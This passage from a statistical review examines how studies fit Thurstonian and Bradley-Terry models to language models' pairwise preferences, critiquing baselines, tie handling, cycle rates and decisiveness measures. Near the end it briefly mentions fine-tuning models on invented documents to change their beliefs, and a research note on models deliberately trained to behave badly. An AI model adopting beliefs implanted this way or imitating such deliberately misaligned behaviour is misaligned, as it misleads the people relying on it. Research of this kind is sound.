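For fixed f, this is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between the true probability and f. The simpler formula (z/k − f)² would be too large on average, because it includes sampling noise as well as any departure from the model. T is the sum of the unbiased estimates over all pairs with at least two responses in the second half.

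Even if the model is true, T is usually above zero because the fitted scores contain errors. To set a threshold, Makur and Singh draw random scores, simulate responses on the observed graph with the observed counts, and recalculate T. The threshold is the 95th percentile of T over 400 simulations. A parametric bootstrap would simulate from the fitted scores instead. Thresholds from evenly spread and clustered scores were nearly identical, but in the main experiments no item could beat another more than 98% of the time, and many language models choose one item over another more consistently than that.

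They applied the test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, which ranks language models by pairwise comparisons of their answers. They started with the five models that appeared most often, added two at a time up to 21, and repeated each test with many random divisions of the data. For small sets, about 10% of the divisions exceeded the threshold, and they judged the equal-variance Thurstonian model adequate for the top nine. With 21 models, about 60% exceeded it, and they considered the departures from the model significant.

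Departures can occur without cycles. Makur and Singh kept the two presentation orders separate, so a preference for whichever answer came first would also count as a departure. The test also becomes more sensitive as models are added. For complete graphs, they suggest a threshold of about 0.75n/k for n items with k comparisons per pair. At the study's maximum of 200 comparisons per pair, this corresponds to an estimated departure of 3.1 percentage points on a typical pair for five models and 1.4 points for 21. Less popular models had fewer comparisons, which reduces this difference. Still, the smaller sets could have passed partly because the test was less sensitive for them.

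### Sample size and the size of a departure

The number of responses affects both tests against chance and tests of the model. The table gives the estimated smallest effect that each kind of test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level, assuming the pairs were fixed in advance, the thresholds are accurate, and answers on most pairs split nearly evenly. Effect sizes are typical values per pair, in percentage points. A departure is a deviation from the best ranking in a random direction on each pair.

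| Design | Ranking against coin flips, 20 responses | Same, 200 responses | Departure from a ranking, 20 responses | Same, 200 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 8,965 pairs | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50 items, 1,225 pairs | 1.7 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 items, 30 pairs | 9 | 3 | 14 | 4 |

With 200 responses per pair in the 500-item design, a test would reject a single ranking because of departures smaller than one percentage point, which hardly affect any prediction. For example, Qwen 3.6 35B's excess deficit on city populations was only 0.0002 but still statistically significant. A rejection should therefore be reported with an effect size, such as the excess deficit or the improvement in held-out error.

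The small design has the opposite problem. A judge could depart from every ranking by 10 points on a typical pair and still usually pass the test. More responses help only if the graph of comparisons has loops.

Collecting data over a longer period can also change what the test measures. Makur and Singh analyzed results from the 12 professional basketball teams with the most games since 2002. A few seasons were consistent with one score per team, but the test increasingly rejected the model as they added seasons. The extra games made the test more sensitive, and the teams' strengths probably also changed over the years.

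Passing a test with few responses is weak evidence of a ranking. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes a violation of weak transitivity as its null hypothesis. For every three items, the test calculates how much the log-likelihood would drop if their probabilities had to form a cycle. At a 5% error rate, it confirms transitivity only if twice the smallest drop exceeds 4.23.

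This is a demanding standard with 20 responses per pair. Even if the judge's majorities follow a ranking, the test can confirm weak transitivity only if each item wins at least 15 of 20 responses against every item two or more places below it. Results between neighboring items can be closer, but two successive 13–7 results down the ranking are not enough. A judge who is indifferent among three items satisfies weak transitivity, but the test would rarely confirm it. Toyoda's simulations used 100 to 900 responses on every pair of up to 15 items, and power generally rose with the number of responses. The test requires the same number of responses on every pair, and Toyoda leaves its extension to sparse graphs for future work.

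## What studies of language models report beside their fit

Mazeika and colleagues reported the fit of their Thurstonian models differently in the two versions of their study. The first, from February 2025, plots the cross-entropy of the fit for each language model against that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Cross-entropy falls as test scores rise, with a correlation of −76.7%. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as preferences becoming more coherent with scale. The plot has no line for a random responder, and its axis runs from 0.2 to 1.0 without a unit. Readers can't tell where chance lies, because a constant prediction of one half has a cross-entropy of 0.693 in natural logarithms but 1.0 in base-2 logarithms.

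The second version, which appeared at NeurIPS later that year, plots accuracy on randomly drawn held-out pairs. Accuracy rises with MMLU scores, with a correlation of 75.6%. This version also fits the same model to a responder that picks "A" or "B" by coin flip, for comparison.

### Cross-entropy and decisiveness

The change of statistic was an improvement, because cross-entropy measures two things at once. If the judge chooses the first item with observed share p and the model predicts q, the cross-entropy per response is

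−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = H(p) + D(p, q)

H(p), the entropy of the judge's answers, is the cross-entropy when q equals p. It is zero for unanimous answers and 0.693 for an even split, whether or not the judge has a ranking. D(p, q) is the extra loss when the prediction q differs from the observed share p, so only this term measures how well a set of scores describes the choices.

Suppose one judge has a strict ranking but picks the higher-ranked item only 70% of the time on every pair. Even a model that predicts these probabilities exactly has a cross-entropy of 0.611. A second judge always answers the same question the same way, but contradicts the ranking on a random fifth of the pairs. A model that gives the higher-ranked item a probability of 0.8 on every pair has a cross-entropy of 0.500. The second judge therefore gets the better score, although the first has more coherent preferences.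 Accuracy orders the two judges correctly, because the ranking predicts 97% of the first judge's majorities over 20 responses and 80% of the second judge's.

Larger language models are also more decisive. In the NeurIPS version, the correlation between average confidence and MMLU scores is 87.3%. Some of the fall in cross-entropy reported in the first version could therefore come from more decisive answers rather than a more consistent ranking.

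Subtracting the entropy of the observed shares from the loss doesn't give a usable measure of coherence either. On the 500-item design with pairs fixed in advance, a fit to coin flips would have an extra loss of 0.024 per response, because equal scores describe coin flips well. The second judge above would have an extra loss of 0.500 and look far less coherent than coin flips.

### The coin-flip responder

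Mazeika and colleagues report an average confidence of 58.7% for the coin-flip responder. To check this value, let X be the number of times that 20 fair flips favor the first item. The confidence on a pair is 1/2 + |X − 10|/20, and the average distance of X from 10 is

E|X − 10| = 10 × C(20, 10)/2²⁰ = 10 × 0.1762 = 1.762

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 flips out of 20. The expected confidence is therefore 1/2 + 1.762/20, or 58.8%. Over 8,965 pairs the average has a standard deviation of 0.07 points, so the reported value is close to what theory predicts.

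The paper gives no rule for handling ties. Counting them all as errors would have given the responder a held-out accuracy of about 41%, and counting them all as matches would have given about 59%. Its actual accuracy was 50.3%, which rules out both methods, but ties could have been dropped, given half credit, or broken at random.

These remaining rules for handling ties can give different results for a real language model. If 10% of GPT-4o's test pairs were exact ties and the analysis dropped them, giving them half credit instead would lower the reported 92.0% to 87.8%. The coin-flip baseline can't show this difference.

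The third statistic is the probability that three outcomes form a cycle. If coin flips decide the three comparisons, two of the eight possible results are cycles, so the probability is 25%, and its base-10 logarithm is −0.602. Mazeika and colleagues report −0.484 for their random responder, which means 33% on the base-10 logarithmic scale used in their plot of cycles.

Ties don't easily explain the gap. Twenty coin flips per pair produce cycles in 14% of triples if a tie can never be part of a cycle, and in 40% if a tie counts as a preference in both directions. A small sample could explain it, since the standard deviation of the rate would be 4.3 percentage points with 100 triples. The text refers to an appendix for the method, but that appendix covers the study's limitations.

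| Statistic | Coin flips, calculated | Coin flips, reported | GPT-4o | Judge with six equal tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.8% | 58.7% | 90.3% | 93% |
| Held-out accuracy | 50% | 50.3% | 92.0% | 91.7% |
| Cyclic triples | 25% | 33% | 2.5% | 0.7% |

The value of 2.5% for GPT-4o converts a reported logarithm of −1.61. It is far below chance under any of the tie rules.

If a judge sorts items into q equal tiers and flips a coin within each tier, a cycle requires all three items to share a tier, so the rate of cycles is 1/(4q²). By this measure, GPT-4o resembles a judge with about three tiers instead of six. However, Mazeika and colleagues drew the triples from the comparison graph. If this was the graph from the fitting stage, it contains many closely matched pairs, so its triples form cycles more often than random triples do.

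### How far the argument about random choices reaches

Mazeika and colleagues argue that approximate transitivity rarely arises by chance, and conclude from this that goodness of fit can distinguish random data from data generated by a utility function.

The argument holds for coin flips and for fixed random preferences, since both average 50% on random held-out pairs.

But the conclusion leaves out everything between random data and a detailed ranking. A judge with six tiers has a utility function with only six values, and its accuracy is almost the same as GPT-4o's. This matters for results that depend on small differences in utility, such as Mazeika and colleagues' estimates of how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for one life in another. An accuracy of 92.0% over 500 varied outcomes doesn't show that differences this fine are real. They check these estimates separately, excluding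 an entity if a smooth curve relating quantity to utility fits it poorly.

This caution applies even more to the weaker language models. The accuracy axis in the NeurIPS version starts at 65%, well above the coin-flip baseline, but a judge whose only preference is a dislike of a fifth of the outcomes would score 66%. A judge who only sorts the outcomes into two equal groups would score 75%.

### Averaging over the two presentation orders

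Mazeika and colleagues compared fits with and without averaging over the two presentation orders. Averaging markedly raised held-out accuracy for many language models. They take this as support for treating position-driven answers as a sign of indifference. In a sample of pairs with confidence below 70%, GPT-4o often favored "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B".

In one of their examples, GPT-4o had to choose between a car and a sum of money. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. At $3,000 it answered "A" both times, whichever option came first.

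Some readers objected that the order of the options can influence answers more than their content does, so the preferences may be weak, or the experiment may mostly measure a habit in how the model responds. Others replied that order effects are just another source of variation, which the variances in a Thurstonian model already allow for.

GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% limits how much position could explain. A pair decided entirely by position averages to an exact tie, or 50% confidence, so such pairs could make up at most 19% of those averaged, and only if responses on all the other pairs were unanimous.

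The reply is right that position can act like noise. If the first option gets a bonus of b in utility, averaging over both orders resembles adding noise of variance b² to the difference between the items. But an otherwise perfectly consistent judge would produce shares of only 0, one half or 1, while the Thurstonian curve changes gradually between 0 and 1.

The gain in accuracy is also weaker evidence of indifference than it appears. Suppose a judge follows a strict ranking on 80% of pairs and always picks the first option on the rest. If the program shows each pair in one random order, the maximum expected accuracy is 90%. Averaging over both orders turns the pairs decided by position into ties. The maximum stays at 90% if ties get half credit, but dropping them raises it to 100% without improving the scores.

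A gain that persisted with half credit would show that averaging had produced better scores. It wouldn't show whether the language model was indifferent or had a preference too weak to overcome its position bias. The example with the car fits both explanations. Allowing "no preference" as an answer could help tell them apart.

### Four later designs

Four later studies fit similar models to very different sets of questions.

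Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight language models to choose between films. Of the 200 films, 80 were critically acclaimed, 80 were commercially successful, and 40 were both. Each language model made 20,000 comparisons over five runs. In each run, the program first aimed for at least 15 comparisons per film, then favored pairs of films with similar Bradley-Terry scores, and finally concentrated on boundaries near the top of the ranking.

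The study of 144 school scenarios, *How AI Systems Think About Education*, tested only GPT-5.1 but asked about every pair, five times in each order. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted 28 rankings, one for each combination of seven language models and four kinds of outcome: religions, nationalities, animals and political policies. It mainly tested whether language models write better when good work would bring about an outcome they prefer, and found that they did not.

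*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses preferences to measure damage from fine-tuning. The study fine-tuned language models on invented documents to change their beliefs, then checked how firmly the models still chose among a fixed set of 500 items.

| Study | Items | Pairs and responses | Choice of pairs | Reported fit | Reported baseline | Chance value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 | 8,965 pairs, 20 responses each | Adaptive | 92.0% held-out accuracy for GPT-4o | Coin flips: 50.3% | 50% |
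| Jee and Shaw | 200 | 20,000 responses; number of pairs not given | Adaptive | 68.9% to 83.0% in five-fold tests over pairs | Coin-flip and Bradley-Terry nulls for cycles; a consistency limit for accuracy | 50% to about 57% |
| *How AI Systems Think About Education* | 144 | 10,296 pairs, 10 responses each | Every pair | 92.8% in-sample accuracy | Random answers for transitivity: about 75%; none for accuracy | About 54% |
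| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | 136 to 168 | About 1,800 to 6,800 pairs, one response per order | Adaptive | 88.9% to 100% held-out accuracy | A threshold of 85%, with no random responder | 50% |
| *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* | 500 | 12,500 comparisons | Adaptive | Fitted decisiveness of 33 to 73 out of 100 after fine-tuning | Unmodified language models: 65 to 85 | At least about 16 for coin flips |

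The 50% baselines assume that ties are dropped or get half credit. The baseline for the education study uses the in-sample formula for majorities and assumes equal variances. The study's item-specific variances could change this baseline slightly, but hardly enough to matter when comparing it with 92.8%.

The accuracies in the table can't be used to rank the studies by coherence, because the studies tested on different kinds of pairs. Mazeika and colleagues predicted the majority choice on random pairs, while Jee and Shaw tested on pairs from their adaptive design, which included many close contests. The same language model could score much lower on the second test than on the first.

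### Cycles among films and school scenarios

Jee and Shaw compared their cycle rates with those from two null models, which used the observed comparison graph and the same number of responses per pair. Among triples of films with all three pairs compared, 3.8% to 12.7% formed cycles. The rate was 25.0% for coin flips and 16.1% to 19.9% for data simulated from each language model's fitted Bradley-Terry scores.

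The coin-flip rate is probably a little too high for an adaptive design. If X beat Y and Y beat Z, then X and Z tend to have different scores, so the program is less likely to compare them. A third result can complete a cycle only in this pattern, so coin flips would form cycles in fewer than 25% of completed triples if the simulation repeated the selection of pairs. Combining five separate runs weakens this effect, which seems unlikely to explain rates as low as 3.8%.

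Jee and Shaw conclude from the Bradley-Terry null that the choices are more coherent than the model assumes. The choices are less noisy than the model assumes, since the simulation draws every answer at random from the fitted probabilities, while the real language models gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question repeatedly. But a strict ranking without noise would produce no cycles, so the observed cycles still need an explanation.

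Occasional errors are one possibility. If a judge has a strict ranking but gives the wrong answer on a random fraction ε of pairs, the probability of a cycle is

ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

The first term covers triples in which only the answer about the top and bottom items is wrong, and the second covers triples in which only that answer is right. Error rates from 4% to 15% give cycles in 3.8% to 12.8% of triples, which spans the observed range. It is therefore impossible to tell from cycle rates alone whether these language models have a single ranking with errors or preferences that no ranking describes. Chawla and colleagues addressed that question with a different null and found more violations than noise around one ranking would produce.

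GPT-5.1's choices formed cycles in 22 of 10,000 random triples of school scenarios, or 0.22%. A judge who sorted the scenarios into three equal tiers and flipped coins within each tier would produce about 2.7%, so GPT-5.1's choices contain a finer order than three tiers. A rate of 0.22% corresponds to about 11 tiers if ties are broken at random, or about seven if ties never count toward a cycle, because ten coin flips often split evenly.

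A judge who answers by position within tiers could avoid cycles altogether, since averaging over both orders would turn every pair within a tier into a tie. But only 9.9% of the scenario pairs were exact ties, so such a judge would need at least about ten tiers of equal size.

### Accuracy with ties, thresholds and limits

The education study's accuracy of 92.79% means that the model matched 9,554 of the 10,296 pairs it was fitted to. The study also reports 1,018 exact ties. There were only 742 mismatches, so the analysis can't have counted every tie as an error. It didn't drop the ties either, because the denominator includes them.

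Accuracy on the remaining pairs would be 92.0% if all the ties counted as matches and 97.5% if half of them did. The tie rule therefore matters more here than the difference between in-sample and held-out accuracy, which is small because every scenario was compared with 143 others.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* held out 5% of pairs, or 459 to 701 per ranking, before adaptive selection. If ties get half credit, coin flips would average 50% on these pairs, and the paper's threshold of 85% is at least 15 standard deviations above that. Two coin flips per pair would tie half the time, so counting every tie as a match would raise the average only to 75%. Coin flips therefore could not plausibly pass under any tie rule. The observed minimum of 88.9% and average of 94.4% also rule out coin flips.

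The film study chose pairs adaptively, which can inflate cross-validated accuracy for coin flips. If the first 1,500 comparisons in a run were effectively random and all the later ones were closely matched, the least-squares approximation puts that accuracy at up to about 57%. The lowest observed accuracy, 68.9%, is still clearly higher.

Jee and Shaw also divide each accuracy by the highest accuracy that the language model's consistency would allow, and report ratios of 82% to 90%. These ratios look high partly because they are measured from zero rather than from chance. A perfectly consistent judge with fixed random preferences would have a ratio of 50%. A judge that flipped a coin for each comparison would have a ratio of 100%, because its accuracy and the highest accuracy its consistency allows would both be 50%.

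Measuring accuracy from chance gives a clearer result. If the lowest accuracy and the lowest ratio belong to the same language model, the limit on its accuracy is 84%. Its accuracy of 68.9% is then 56% of the way from 50% to that limit. Measured from a coin-flip baseline of 57%, it is only 44% of the way.

### Order built into the items

A language model can pass all these tests by following a simple pattern in the list of items. The education study used three scenarios for each of 48 principles: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. A judge who recognized only these three grades, and chose at random between scenarios of the same grade, would get a held-out accuracy of 83.6%. In-sample accuracy would be about 86%, because the scores would also fit some of the random choices. Most of the gap between chance and the reported 92.8% could therefore come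 from how the scenarios were written, although the low cycle rate suggests some additional order.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* shows an even stronger pattern in the number of people saved. Each of its religion outcomes describes saving some number of people from a particular group. For all seven language models, the three highest-ranked outcomes save 1,000 people each, and the three lowest-ranked save one person each.

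Six groups appear in the published rankings. If the 168 religion outcomes paired each group with the same 28 numbers, a judge who always chose the larger number and ignored religion would score 98.5%, compared with the reported average of 98.6%. Such a judge would also pass the study's consistency check, which tests whether saving more people from the same group has a higher utility by correlating the number saved with fitted utility within each group. The average correlation across religions, animals and countries is 0.9998.

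Choosing the larger number is a reasonable and coherent preference, but it means that high accuracy is only weak evidence that the order of the religions themselves is stable. Using only pairs with equal numbers would test that stability directly.

The policy outcomes have no such numbers, and their average accuracy is lower, at 92.1%. Individual results range from 88.9% to 95.8%. Sorting the policies into equal tiers would take about five to twelve tiers to match those results. Sorting them into two equal political camps would give only 75%.

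For films, the obvious pattern is a preference for critical acclaim. Acclaimed films that were not commercial hits won 65.6% to 87.8% of comparisons against hits that were not acclaimed. A judge who always preferred the 120 acclaimed films to the other 80, and had no other preferences, would score 74% on random pairs.

That rule doesn't fully describe the language models. Membership in the three groups explains only 27% of the variance in their film scores. Adding each film's era, number of IMDb votes and average IMDb rating raises this to 54%. The increase shows that the order within the groups is partly systematic, since random choices would not be expected to correlate with audience ratings.

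### Agreement between separate rankings

Repeating the whole experiment gives another check on a ranking. Jee and Shaw ran theirs five times on each language model, and the average rank correlation between runs ranged from 0.831 to 0.925 across models. They argue that if early chance results had driven their adaptive procedure, the rankings would have differed each time.

If answers were coin flips, the expected correlation between runs would be zero. Random preferences that stay fixed across runs are a better null, because the language models answered so consistently. With 4,000 comparisons per run, each film meets about 40 opponents. If the pairs are chosen at random, about eight of those opponents reappear in another run. Only those results are shared, so the expected correlation is 8/40, or 0.2. The observed correlations are far higher, which supports Jee and Shaw's argument.

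Mazeika and colleagues made a similar comparison across languages, typing errors, question wordings, option labels and long passages of unrelated software material. As a baseline, they generated random utilities and correlated them with the real ones. For 500 outcomes, these correlations average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.045.

This baseline shows that high correlations don't arise between unrelated lists of numbers. It doesn't cover a judge who picks at random on each pair but always gives the same answer to that pair. If two versions of the experiment asked this judge about the same pairs, both fits would give identical scores, for a correlation of 1. If each version used an independent random selection of 8,965 pairs, the correlation would be about 0.07. High agreement is therefore evidence of a ranking only if the two versions ask about largely different pairs.

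A stable ranking can also depend on the question. Jee and Shaw found average correlations of 0.843 to 0.884 among the rankings produced by prompts asking which film a language model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste. When they asked which film it would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with those rankings was about 0.3.

### Decisiveness as a measure of coherence

The education study reports that 82.1% of GPT-5.1's preferences were clear, meaning that the ten responses did not split evenly. Coin flips would reach 75.4%, because ten flips land 5–5 24.6% of the time. The study's count of exact ties implies 90.1% rather than 82.1%, but neither figure is strong evidence of a preference. Its stricter category, splits of at least 8–2, is much more informative because it includes 78.8% of pairs, compared with 10.9% for coin flips.

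*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses the fitted probabilities instead of the observed shares. It averages |2P − 1| over all pairs of items, where P is the fitted probability of choosing the first item, and multiplies the average by 100. The result is 0 if every choice is even and 100 if every choice is certain. The researchers adapted the approach from Arcadia Alignment's *your model organisms might be fried*, an informal research note on language models deliberately trained to behave badly.

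The unmodified language model Qwen3-14B scored 65.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the invented documents reduced this to 33.4. Grafting, the researchers' alternative, trains an earlier version of the model and adds the resulting change in weights to the finished one. It reduced the score to 44.5. For Llama-3.3-70B, the score fell from 84.8 to 41.6 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 73.3 with grafting.

These scores mix coherence with decisiveness, as cross-entropy does. A judge that firmly ranks two tiers of items but has no preference within a tier would score 50. A judge with three such tiers would score 67, about the same as the unmodified Qwen3-14B. A judge with a complete ranking but hesitant answers could score lower than either.

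The chance value isn't zero for coin flips. With 12,500 comparisons, each of the 500 items appears in about 50. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the pairs are fixed in advance, an item's score has a variance of about 1/50. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √(2/50), or 0.2, and an average size of

0.2 × √(2/π) = 0.16

This corresponds to a decisiveness of 16. Adaptive pairing spreads the scores further apart, so the real value for coin flips should be higher. If it tripled the spread, as it did for the essay scores in the exam trial, decisiveness would be about 41. A judge who always picks the same position would have a decisiveness near 0 after averaging over both orders.

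Grafting's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning doesn't depend on the chance baseline, because both methods are scored on the same test. But the baseline affects how severe the damage from fine-tuning looks. Measured against a baseline of 16, ordinary fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of Qwen3-14B's decisiveness above chance. If a simulation of the adaptive procedure gave a baseline near 33, the fine-tuned model's score would be no higher than that of random answers.
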